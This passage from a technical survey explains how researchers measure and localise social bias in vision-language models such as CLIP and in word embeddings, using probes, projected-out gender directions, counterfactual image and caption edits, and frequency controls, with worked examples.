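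Shuffling can't expose a confound, for the same reason the permutation test can't. If the women in the sample mostly stand in kitchens, the probe may learn to detect kitchens. Testing it on scenes that didn't occur in training helps, and matched backgrounds help more. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) introduces LALS, a score that compares the vector of each image patch with the embeddings of gendered words. The paper checks the score on images of the same kitchen with nobody in it, with a man, with a woman and with both. On ten pictures without people, LALS averaged 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. A probe needs the same check, because one that classifies an empty kitchen as "woman" is relying on the background.

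Marin-Llobet and colleagues also trained a probe on 200 pictures in which the person's gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy at the fourth layer. On pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, its output correlated only moderately with LALS ($r=0.52$). They point out that such a probe relies on overt cues, which the ambiguous pictures lack.

### Directions from images and from text

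The weight vector $w$ is also a direction in the embedding space, and moving an embedding along it makes the probe more confident that the picture shows a woman. A simpler way to get a gender direction from labelled photographs is to subtract the average embedding of men from that of women. In CLIP, the researcher can also do without photographs and subtract two sentences:

$$d_{\text{image}}=\bar v_F-\bar v_M\qquad d_{\text{text}}=e_{\text{a photo of a woman}}-e_{\text{a photo of a man}}$$

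The text version goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" in word embeddings trained on news articles, and compared occupations with the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she". The same subtraction with pleasant and unpleasant words gives a valence direction. Yasser and colleagues use concept directions to rank attention heads.

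The image and text directions can differ. The image direction, like the image factor of $G$, includes differences in clothing and rooms, while the text direction contains whatever CLIP learned from sentences with "woman" and "man". Contrastive training rewards matching a picture to its whole caption, but does not require the two directions to be parallel. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) compares text prompts with a classifier trained on labelled CLIP embeddings of faces. The prompts identified gender correctly 95.1% of the time and the classifier 96.2%. For age groups, the figures were 39.8% and 60.1%, so the embeddings contain much more information about age than the prompts can extract.

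This matters for methods that explain image classifiers in words. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested one on chest X-rays with CLIP and a medical version, UniMedCLIP. The method first trains a logistic regression to recognise an enlarged heart from the image embeddings. It then approximates the weight vector $\beta$ of this classifier as a sum of word embeddings,

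$$\beta\approx\sum_k c_k e_k$$

and treats each coefficient $c_k$ as the importance of word $k$. To see whether the method would find a known bias, Bertolini and colleagues altered the images of one class only. When they blurred them, the coefficient of "blurred" rose in CLIP, though hardly in UniMedCLIP. When they changed the brightness, both models responded, CLIP through "dark" and UniMedCLIP through "bright".

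Bertolini and colleagues then linked the disease to sex by making men more common among the patients with enlarged hearts, in steps of 5, 15 and 25%. This should have raised the coefficient of "male" and lowered that of "female", but both barely changed, and "female" had the higher coefficient in both models. They suspect that the image and text encoders represent sex differently, and found that both models matched the X-rays better with "male" than with "female" overall.

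Alternatively, the classifiers may not have used sex. The method can't rule this out because it had only 18 words for this test, and it misses any part of $\beta$ that no combination of these words can reproduce. A better test would take a sex direction from labelled X-rays and check whether $\beta$ turned towards it as the injected bias grew.

### Encoded, correlated or used

Three claims are easy to confuse: that gender can be decoded from the embeddings, that the gender direction correlates with an occupation, and that the model relies on gender when it chooses a label. Let $u$ be a gender direction of length 1 and $t=e_{\text{nurse}}-e_{\text{doctor}}$. CLIP's preference for "nurse" over "doctor" then splits into two parts:

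$$v\cdot t=(v\cdot u)(u\cdot t)+v_\perp\cdot t$$

Here $v_\perp$ is what remains of the embedding after subtracting its component along $u$. Gender is decodable along $u$ if $v\cdot u$ differs between women and men. Gender correlates with the occupation if $u\cdot t$ isn't zero. The gender component changes the score only if both are true. If $u$ and $t$ are at right angles, a probe could identify gender perfectly along $u$, but the component along $u$ would have no effect on the choice between "nurse" and "doctor".

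The formula works for CLIP because CLIP's last step is a dot product. When more layers follow, as in LLaVA, they can amplify the gender component or leave it unused, so the researcher has to change that component and observe the output.

Researchers sometimes infer from a correlation that a model uses group membership. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's text embeddings for two hair colours with those for "male" and "female". One hair colour had similarities of 0.83 to "male" and 0.78 to "female", and the other had 0.77 and 0.85. They take this to imply that the classifier uses gender, but they compared only sentences, not photographs. Sourget and colleagues are more careful and state that their probes don't show that the models use the attributes they probed for as shortcuts.

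In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), Askari and Golnari used a linear probe to identify sex from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an X-ray encoder, with an AUC of 1.00. Yet disease classifiers trained on these embeddings misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy about equally often. Age was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.90, but the rate of these errors was 13.6 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Similar error rates don't prove that a classifier ignores sex, but these results show that the strength of an encoding is a poor guide to the harm it does.

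A model's answer can be the opposite of what it encodes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four generative models pictures of hairdressers whose gender was not visible. The models' middle layers leaned female, but when the models had to guess, they answered "male" for 88 to 97% of the pictures.

### Projecting a direction out

To test whether a model relies on a direction, the researcher removes it and measures the bias again. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the directions to remove, the projector is

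$$P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Multiplying an embedding by $P$ removes the part that a linear combination of the columns can express. The inverse corrects for the columns' lengths and any overlap between them.

In two dimensions, take the single direction $A=(3,4)^\top$. Then $A^\top A=9+16=25$ and

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

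Suppose a photograph of a female doctor has the embedding (2, 1), one of a male doctor has (−1, 0), and $t$ is (0.2, 0.1). To keep the numbers simple, the vectors don't have length 1. The woman's score for "nurse" over "doctor" is 0.5 and the man's is −0.2, a gap of 0.7. The projector turns the embeddings into (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.64, 0.48). Their scores become 0.10 and −0.08, which reduces the gap to 0.18. About three quarters of the original gap therefore depended on the removed direction.

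The rest survives because the two photographs differ by (3, 1), which isn't parallel to (3, 4). Such a mismatch is likely when the direction comes from text. *BendVLM* (2024) makes the same point about search queries, which may still match one group's images better after an attribute's text directions are removed.

Removing the photographs' own difference, (3, 1), would reduce the gap to exactly zero even if that difference were due entirely to scrubs, so it would prove nothing about gender. The direction should therefore come from other photographs or from text, and removing a random direction should have much less effect.

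Chuang and colleagues apply the projector only to the text vectors. Before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, this gives the same scores as applying it to the image vectors, since $(Pv)\cdot t=v\cdot(Pt)$. They build the projector from the vectors of whole prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", so it also removes what the prompts have in common. They consider directions defined by a few prompts noisy, and add a calibration step that pulls together pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". In a test on hair colour with a large CLIP model, the combination of gender and hair colour with the lowest accuracy was 14.9 percentage points below the average originally, 15.9 after plain projection and 10.1 after calibration.

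The calibrated version doesn't always help either. When Al Sahili and colleagues applied it to crime-related labels on face photographs, the smaller CLIP model's gender skew fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but the larger model's rose from 0.23 to 1.09. The larger model also gave crime labels to 30% of all faces, up from 13%. Because the projection changes so much else, it is weak evidence about what the original model relied on.

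Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-VL, a generative model, uses the gender information it encodes. They removed a gender direction derived from text from the image vectors at layer 16, then asked the model to guess the gender of people in ambiguous pictures, using 20 pictures per occupation. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at zero for firefighters. The model had evidently been using this information, although removing it made the answers more male. In the reverse experiment, adding a female direction derived from photographs changed "male" answers to "female", while adding a random vector of the same length did not.

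Removal can also destroy information that the task needs. If most nurses in the data are women, the gender direction contains some information about nursing. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows this loss in language models that had to work out which profession a pronoun referred to. After standard linear removal, the models relied much less on the facts in the sentence. A drop in accuracy after a projection therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on gender itself.

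### What survives the removal

A more thorough method, LEACE, changes the embeddings as little as possible while giving all groups the same average. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) explains that this is enough to stop any linear classifier from predicting the group. Nonlinear classifiers may still succeed. Suppose half the women have the value −1 on some axis, the other half have +1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average 0 and a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, but the distance from zero separates them perfectly.

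Nonlinear classifiers can still recover group membership from real embeddings after linear erasure. Askari and Golnari used LEACE, a linear method, to remove sex, race and age together. For sex in RAD-DINO, the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.683, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.998 to 0.994. The linear probe may have stayed above 0.5 because they fitted LEACE to single X-rays and tested it on per-patient averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar result for text: a nonlinear classifier recovered gender from word embeddings with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE.

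Linear removal can still change a classifier's predictions. With another medical encoder, BiomedCLIP, it reduced the excess of missed diagnoses among patients under 40 from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Askari and Golnari removed all three attributes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing age information alone.

### Leakage and balanced data

An older approach looks for gender in a model's predictions instead of its embeddings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained image classifiers to name objects or actions, then trained a second network, the "attacker", to guess a person's gender from the predictions alone. They call its accuracy model leakage, $\lambda_M$. Correct labels reveal gender too, since some objects appear more often with women, so they also measured dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$, from the true labels. For a fair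 comparison, they flipped true labels at random until these were only as accurate as the model, with an accuracy score of $a$. The difference is the bias amplification:

$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

For objects in the COCO dataset, the attacker identified gender correctly 70.5% of the time from the model's predictions (model leakage) and 60.5% of the time from true labels with errors added to match the model's accuracy (adjusted dataset leakage), an amplification of about 10 points. Wang and colleagues then selected a subset in which each object appeared almost equally often with men and women. Model leakage fell to 63.2% and adjusted dataset leakage to 52.9%, so the amplification was still about 10 points. For actions, the amplification rose slightly, from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

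Their explanation is that a dataset can't be balanced on features that nobody has labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may use children as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the model will then predict cooking too often for women, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. Part of the amplification may also come from how it was measured. The attacker was given the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and numerical scores can reveal more.

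*DPA* (2024) says that leakage detects amplification in balanced datasets, where earlier measures based on co-occurrence fail. It also notes that leakage has no direction, meaning that it doesn't separate the effect of gender on the predicted activity from the effect of the activity on the predicted gender. Later researchers developed directional measures to separate the two. Leakage is still used, and *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) averages it over five runs because the random label flips make single results noisy.

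## Finding the visual features that carry an association

A doctor's face, her scrubs and the ward behind her could each bring a photograph's embedding closer to that of the word "nurse". Ordinary photographs mix these cues, so researchers have to alter the pictures to separate them. They hide part of a picture by cropping or covering it, or they make a counterfactual image, a second version that differs from the first in one respect.

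### What remains when the person is hidden

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, searched two widely used photo collections, COCO and OpenImages, for visual cues that correlate with gender labels. They hid different parts of the photographs and each time trained a new classifier to tell pictures labelled "female" from pictures labelled "male". These are the AUCs for COCO, where 0.5 means guessing:

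| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The background, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 0.796 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.754 |
| The person's silhouette alone | 0.748 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
| The same points, rescaled and centred to leave only the pose | 0.580 |
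| A white rectangle with the person's size and place | 0.580 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 0.580 |
| The position of the person's centre | 0.515 |

An image's average colour, which is only three numbers, predicts the gender label better than chance, and does about as well in OpenImages (0.591) as in COCO. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are light-skinned and photographed close up. People labelled female also fill more of the picture in COCO, 18% on average compared with 13% for people labelled male.

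The table also shows that hiding one cue at a time can make each look unimportant when the cues overlap, as the person and the background do here. Hiding the background lowers the AUC by only 0.007, yet the background alone, with the person's silhouette blacked out, reaches 0.796. The mask itself can also reveal information. A blacked-out silhouette still shows the outline of hair and clothes. Replacing it with a rectangle lowers the AUC to 0.708, though even the rectangle shows how large the person is.

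Meister and colleagues trained each classifier on the altered pictures, so their results describe the photographs and don't show that CLIP associates grass with men. The results do show that hiding people doesn't remove gender information from a dataset. They also tested an adversarial method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that learns to erase gender cues, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. But the background takes up most of a typical picture, so the method probably still erased pixels of people at a higher rate than background pixels.

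### Altering only the test pictures

To find out which cues an existing model relies on, researchers leave the model unchanged and compare its bias on original and altered pictures. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, did this with four sets of gender-labelled photographs. They blacked out 10 to 30% of the objects, blurred the background, or shifted the hue or brightness. People could still recognise the gender in at least 99.5% of the altered pictures.

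In one common CLIP model, ViT-B/32, blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the search skew (MaxSkew@1000) by 12 to 22%, depending on the photographs. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 5 to 43%. Even the strongest hue shifts changed it by at most 7.4%, and the strongest brightness shifts by less than 3%.

Some of the larger percentages in the paper come from small starting values. Weakly blurring the background increased the bias of LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model, by 166% on COCO. Before the blurring, the model answered "yes" to questions about traits, skills and jobs 1.1 percentage points more often for women than for men, and afterward the difference was 3.0 points. Either the sharp background had been hiding part of the difference, or the blur itself added to it. These results show that context changes the score, but they don't support Hirota and colleagues' stronger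 conclusion that current benchmarks measure responses to spurious features rather than gender bias, because a gap that grows when the background is blurred can't be due to the background alone.

Images with black boxes or blurred rooms are also unusual, and a model may respond to that. Covering random patches of the same size would show how much of the change comes from covering any part of the image.

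### Swapping the background or the face

Swapping backgrounds avoids the black boxes. The researcher cuts out the people and pastes each of them onto every background, so that women and men appear in the same places equally often. Suppose a hospital ward raises the score for "nurse" over "doctor" by 0.020 compared with an office, whoever stands in it, and a woman scores 0.015 higher than a man in either place. If 80% of the women but only 20% of the men were originally photographed on wards, the gap in the original photographs is

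$$G=0.015+0.020\times(0.8-0.2)=0.027$$

Swapping the backgrounds reduces the gap by 0.012, to 0.015, so 0.012 of the original gap came from where the subjects were photographed. The gap divides into these two parts only because the ward has the same effect on both groups' scores. If it raised the score more for women, the size of each part would depend on which backgrounds the researcher chose. Pasting also leaves visible edges, so the swapped images should be compared with images of people cut out and pasted onto another background of the same kind as the original.

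The reverse experiment keeps the scene and changes the face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image generator to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, and told the generator to keep the clothes, pose, lighting and background.

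They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick a salary bracket for each person and compared the answers with those for an older set of photographs in which the scene also varies. They measured how far each group's answers differed from the answers overall. For Black people, this divergence was 19.4 with uncontrolled scenes and 3.9 with face-only edits, and for men it was 11.7 and 4.7. For education levels, however, the divergence for Black people was larger with face-only edits (4.9 against 2.5), so uncontrolled scenes can hide differences as well as exaggerate them. The two sets contain different people and photographs, so the drop from 19.4 to 3.9 is not an estimate of how much the scene contributes.

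Changing only the face still changed the models' decisions. Shown two versions of the same photograph, the models favoured the male versions when asked which person earned more and the female versions when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. These answers come from finished systems, but researchers could put the same pictures through an image encoder and compute $G$.

### Expression, lighting and pose

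*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* measures CLIP's embeddings directly, using 18,000 artificial faces. A generator produced 100 starting faces and turned each into six people: a man and a woman each of Asian, Black and White appearance. Each person appears in 30 versions, which are the original plus nine with other ages, nine with other degrees of smiling or frowning, seven with other lighting and four with other head poses.

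The score of a face $v$ on a trait dimension $D$, such as warmth, is its average similarity to captions with trait words ("a photo of a friendly person") minus its similarity to the same captions without them:

$$\Delta(v,D)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in D}\big[\cos(v,e_a)-\cos(v,e_{\text{neutral}})\big]$$

The researchers then drew pairs of faces that differed in only one attribute and recorded the absolute difference between their scores. They did this 1,000 times for each of eight trait dimensions. Smiling changed the scores more than age did ($p<0.001$). Lighting changed them about as much as age ($p=0.06$), and overall the effects of race, gender and age were comparable to those of expression, lighting and pose. The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender.

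An absolute difference doesn't show whether a face became more or less similar to a trait, which matters when traits are positive or negative. As a face went from a frown to a smile, its similarity to positive traits rose and its similarity to negative ones fell. Changes in lighting and pose tended to move its similarity to both kinds of trait in the same direction, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.79. An embedding association test would cancel most of the effect of lighting and pose, because it subtracts similarity to unpleasant attributes from similarity to pleasant ones, but it wouldn't cancel the effect of expression. If one group smiles more in the test photographs, that group will lie closer to pleasant attributes for a reason that has nothing to do with race or gender.

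The effect of a smile also depends on who is smiling. Of all six groups, Black women had the lowest competence scores when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. Black women could therefore rank last in a test set of mostly serious portraits and first in one of mostly cheerful portraits. In two collections of real photographs, where nobody had controlled the expression, the six groups' scores overlapped much more and the pattern for Black women was unclear.

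The order of the attributes depends on how far the researchers changed each one, because a broader smile and a few more years of age can't be measured in the same unit. The size of the changes may also explain why lighting mattered here but hardly at all for Hirota and colleagues, who shifted brightness by at most 30 steps on a 255-step scale. The artificial faces differ in the direction of the light, which changes a face's appearance much more.

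### Clothing, hair and colour

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) compared many more cues. They generated 500 faces and made about 50 edited versions of each, with one change per version, such as glasses, a beard or a different outfit. For each of the 15,726 images that remained after filtering, six open generative models chose between pairs of words such as "competent" and "incompetent". The researchers measured the effect of an edit as the change in how often a model picked the favourable word.

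Averaged over all 25 word pairs, clothing raised this share by 4.6 percentage points, facial hair by 4.2, make-up by 3.7 and glasses by 3.5. Hairstyle changes lowered it by about 2.3 points and skin blemishes by about 2. Kolli and colleagues emphasise that about 15 of the 34 attributes they tested account for nearly 80% of the total effect, but 15 is almost half of the attributes, so the effect is not as concentrated as the 80% figure suggests.

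The figure for clothing is the least reliable because the clothing pictures show the whole body, while all the others show only the head and shoulders. This difference in framing might explain why even casual and sporty clothes raised the scores in every age group. Comparing two outfits avoids the problem, since both pictures are full-length. For thin people, business clothes raised the favourable share by 9.4 points and worn-out clothes lowered it by 18.2.

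Averaging over women and men can also hide an effect. Long hair lowered men's scores by 2.1 points and raised women's by 0.6. Several piercings lowered men's scores by 2.3 points and raised women's by 1.1, so the average is close to zero.

The colour of one garment can change how strongly a model's internal representation of a person is associated with a gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues took pictures of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible and changed only the colour of the hat or the scrubs. In an early layer of Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the male association of the construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association of the nurses compared with blue ones.

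A cue can also be changed in an image's embedding rather than in the image itself. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) strengthens or weakens single features of celebrity portraits using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features. In a gender classifier built on CLIP, the "bearded" feature pushed the prediction towards male, "glasses" did so moderately, and "blondes" pushed it towards female. This method needs no image generator, but its results are only as reliable as the feature names are accurate.

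### Edits that change too much

Image generators learned from photographs in which these cues go together, so a request to change one cue may change several. Hirota and colleagues avoided generators for this reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their face edits can also alter perceived age, expression, hair or the collar. They found that 97.9% of the edited faces showed the intended race and gender, but this check doesn't measure unintended changes. More reassuringly, the pattern of their results stayed similar with a different editor.

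Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, point out that earlier sets of counterfactual images contain accidental colour differences. They generated 18,360 pictures of people at work, varying gender, race and colour tone (white, red or blue) separately. However, the blue pictures contain about 5% less red and green than the white ones and no more blue, so they are darker as well as bluer. Choi and colleagues also dropped every occupation in which any picture's CLIP similarity to its description was below 0.2. They tested other models, but anyone testing CLIP on this set would be using pictures that CLIP helped select.

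To measure the effect of editing itself, a researcher can use a control edit that, for example, turns a woman's face into that of another woman of the same race and age, and see how much the score changes. Kolli and colleagues needed such a check because one generator made their original faces and another made the edited versions. Their edits to accessories and piercings partly provide it. These had average effects of less than half a point, so passing a face through the second generator probably changes the score little by itself.

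### Cues that partly define the group

Even perfect editing would leave a harder problem, because most gender labels depend partly on hair, make-up and dress. If the gap shrinks when a researcher removes these cues, one reason may be that observers would no longer call the people in the pictures women. Meister and colleagues go further and call the "gender" that such classifiers predict nearly incoherent, since it may amount to whichever gender is more likely to appear holding an object such as an umbrella.

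There is also no gender-neutral version of a person's appearance to use for comparison. Short hair and plain overalls are gendered too, and the models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested usually guessed "male" when a worker's gender was hidden. The researchers leave open whether a model that links pink with women is biased or accurately reflects a convention. People also infer gender from pink scrubs, but the color doesn't indicate whether the wearer is a doctor.

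Cues can be ranked without a neutral person by comparing the scores of two specified pictures, such as the same figure in pink and in blue scrubs. That comparison is well defined whatever one thinks gender consists of. Such rankings can also hold across models. Kolli and colleagues found the same order of categories in all six models they tested, although the average absolute effect of clothing ranged from 8.8 to 17.6 points.

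This reply doesn't justify a statement such as "clothing accounts for 40% of the gender bias". Long hair helps women and harms men, so it has no single effect to subtract from the effect of gender. For the doctors, a researcher can instead measure $G$ with everyone in scrubs and again with everyone in white coats. Each result is the gap for people dressed that way, and if the two differ, the bias depends on the combination of person and clothes.

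## Finding the syntactic and semantic features of text that carry an association

The gap $G$ depends on the captions as much as on the photographs, because one of its two factors is the difference between the vectors for "nurse" and "doctor". Even if everyone in the photographs wore scrubs, the result might change if the captions described what the people do instead of naming their jobs. Text is easier to edit than a photograph, but a single word has a meaning, a valence, a part of speech and a frequency, and any of these may bring its vector closer to pictures of women.

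### Changing one feature of a caption at a time

A minimal pair consists of two captions that differ in one feature. Even short captions rarely allow a perfectly clean change:

| Feature | Caption pair | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a doctor" | Frequency |
| Valence | "a photo of a kind doctor", "a photo of a cruel doctor" | The facial expression that fits |
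| Part of speech | "a photo of a cook", "a photo of someone cooking" | Whether cooking is the person's job |
| Word order | "a woman examining a man", "a man examining a woman" | Nothing, since the words are the same |
| Pronoun | "the doctor and her patient", "the doctor and his patient" | Frequency |
| Grammatical gender | Spanish "la computadora", "el ordenador" (both "the computer") | The region where people use the word |
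| Name | "a photo of Julia", "a photo of Adam" | Frequency, typical age, famous bearers |
| Frequency | "a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a physician" | Formality |
| Naming the group | "a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a female doctor" | Length |

For two captions $c$ and $c'$, the researcher computes

$$H=(\bar v_F-\bar v_M)\cdot(e_c-e_{c'})$$

A positive $H$ means that replacing $c'$ with $c$ raises the similarity more for pictures of women than for pictures of men. To test whether a feature carries the link between women and nursing, the researcher computes $G$ under two wordings. Suppose $G$ is 0.020 with the nouns "nurse" and "doctor" and 0.012 with verb phrases for the same work. Then 0.008 of the gap depends on the wording. That difference might come from a quirk of one word, since "nursing" also means breastfeeding, so the comparison needs many occupations and several templates.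 It also needs a control edit that should make no difference, such as "a colour photo of a doctor".

CLIP compares images only with the vector at the end of the text sequence, but the vectors at individual words can show which word introduces a change. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each position receives no information from later words. The vector at "doctor" is therefore identical in "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient", whatever the model has learned about doctors. It can change in "a female doctor", because "female" comes before "doctor". If it moves along a gender direction while the end-of-sequence vector keeps the same similarities to photographs of women and men, the encoder has encoded "female", but this hasn't affected how the text matches the images. Comparing the word vectors directly with images would be a mistake, because training never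 matched them to images.

### Word meaning and part of speech

Most of what researchers know about these features comes from static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) tested the most frequent words in two sets of static embeddings trained on web text, GloVe (2014) and fastText (2017). For each word, they calculated the score $s(w,A,B)$ from the embedding association test, with eight female words such as "she" and "daughter" as $A$ and eight male words as $B$. They then divided the score by the standard deviation of the word's similarities to these 16 words to get an effect size, which is positive when the word is more strongly associated with the female words.

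Of the 1,000 most frequent words, 774 lean male in GloVe and 651 in fastText. Many lean only slightly. In GloVe, 215 of the 1,000 have an effect above 0.5 in either direction, and 178 of these lean male.

To see what such words are about, Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent female-associated GloVe words and the 1,000 most frequent male-associated ones, all with an effect size of at least 0.5, and used an algorithm to group each list into 11 clusters of similar vectors. The female clusters include beauty, fashion, cooking, health and relationships, women's names, and two clusters of sexual or obscene words. The male clusters include engineering, technology companies, sports, religion, war and men's names. "Girl", "teen" and "Mom" are in the sexual clusters, and "CEO" and "chairman" are among the men's names. Other clusters have no obvious link to stereotypes. One male cluster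 consists of foreign words such as "del" and "que", and capitalisation separates several clusters because capitalised words are common in headlines.

In the same embeddings, gender is weakly linked to valence, or pleasantness. Among nearly 20,000 words, people rated female-leaning words slightly more pleasant, with rank correlations of 0.07 in GloVe and 0.14 in fastText. They rated male-leaning words higher on dominance (0.20 and 0.07) and on arousal, meaning how active or exciting a word is (0.12 in both).

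The part-of-speech results are less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests, which describes the top male words as typically verbs and the top female words as typically adjectives and adverbs. These are the counts for the 10,000 most frequent words on each side:

| Part of speech | GloVe: female | GloVe: male | fastText: female | fastText: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 7,819 | 7,844 | 8,581 | 8,109 |
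| Verbs | 769 | 594 | 482 | 613 |
| Adjectives | 857 | 495 | 570 | 524 |
| Adverbs | 133 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| Other | 422 | 1,022 | 312 | 685 |

Verbs and adverbs are more common among female-associated words in GloVe but among male-associated words in fastText. Only adjectives are more common among female-associated words in both. The clearest difference is in the "other" row, where two thirds of the male-associated GloVe words are numbers, dates and measurements.

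A larger comparison supports the claim about verbs but contradicts the one about adverbs. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, averaged the gender association of each word class over 12 language models, leaving out function words, gendered words and nouns for people. Verbs leaned male by 0.18 standard deviations and adverbs by 0.22, while nouns for physical things leaned female by 0.12. However, Caliskan and colleagues counted word classes among frequent gendered words, whereas Guilbeault and Desikan averaged over all words of a class, including rare ones.

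Guilbeault and Desikan link this to abstraction. People had rated about 100,000 words and phrases from abstract to concrete, and the more abstract ones leaned male in all 12 models. The average correlation was 0.17, so abstraction accounts for about 3% of the variation. For single words it was 0.09, and controlling for word frequency left it nearly unchanged. Abstraction can't fully explain the word-class results, because adjectives are also abstract but did not lean male.

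A bias in CLIP that looks like a stereotype about a job could therefore come from the kind of word in the caption. But these results concern text-only embeddings, and none shows that CLIP places verbs or abstract words closer to pictures of men. Guilbeault and Desikan studied about 12 million images from Google searches, but they counted the faces in them and did not measure image embeddings. More abstract search terms returned a larger share of male faces, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.07 without the searches that returned no faces, which had been counted as 0% male.

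### Frequency and names

The male lean of frequent words may be partly an artefact of the measure. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings on English Wikipedia and measured bias with the same 16 gendered words as Caliskan and colleagues. Frequent words again leaned male. They then trained new embeddings on five randomly shuffled versions of Wikipedia. Shuffling kept every word's frequency but removed its context, and with it any stereotype. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still leaned strongly male.

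Their explanation is that word embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, so a frequent word may lie closer to "he" simply because both are frequent. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias* (2022) supports this explanation with an experiment that varied how often "he" appeared in the training text while keeping "she" almost constant. In GloVe, adding more instances of "he" made words with over 100,000 occurrences look more male and words with under 10,000 look more female, which could reverse their ranking by gender bias. The effect appeared in words that people consider female, male or neutral.

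Valentini and colleagues compared the embedding measure with one that counts words directly. For a word $x$, it is

$$\text{Bias}(x)=\ln\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

where $P(x\mid A)$ is the probability of finding $x$ near a female word and $P(x\mid B)$ the probability of finding it near a male word. If "nurse" makes up 20 of every million words near female words and 5 of every million near male words, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. Because each probability is relative to its own group of gendered words, the greater number of male pronouns cancels out. In the shuffled text, this measure showed only a slight male skew that was about the same at all frequencies.

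These experiments make the finding that 77% of frequent words lean male weaker evidence of a male default in what people write. They don't show how much of the 77% is an artefact, since Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on different text. CLIP might have a similar problem, but testing this by shuffling its captions would require retraining it. A check that takes less compute is to compare each stereotyped word with neutral words of similar frequency, preferably measured in image captions.

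Caliskan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in language models, the representations of the rarest names of marginalised groups have the most negative valence and change least with context. A test that compares common European American names with rarer African American ones therefore confounds race with frequency. Matching the names by frequency helps, although CLIP may also associate a name with pictures of one famous person.

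### Measuring valence in context

In a text transformer, a description of a group can also change the vectors of the words after it. *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) measures this effect on the word "person" by changing only the words before it. The study covers five language models, including GPT-Neo and T5. Ordinary cosine similarity measures meaning less reliably in the upper layers of these models.

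They first obtained the vectors of 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "rainbow", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "vomit" and "prison". A linear support vector classifier then finds the boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The direction $u$ at right angles to this boundary is the valence direction, and the valence of any vector $v$ is

$$S(v,u)=\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}$$

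A probe's success on its training words proves little, so Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues compared its valence scores for 399 other words with human ratings. The correlation in GPT-Neo's top layer was 0.81, versus 0.56 for the method based on cosine similarity.

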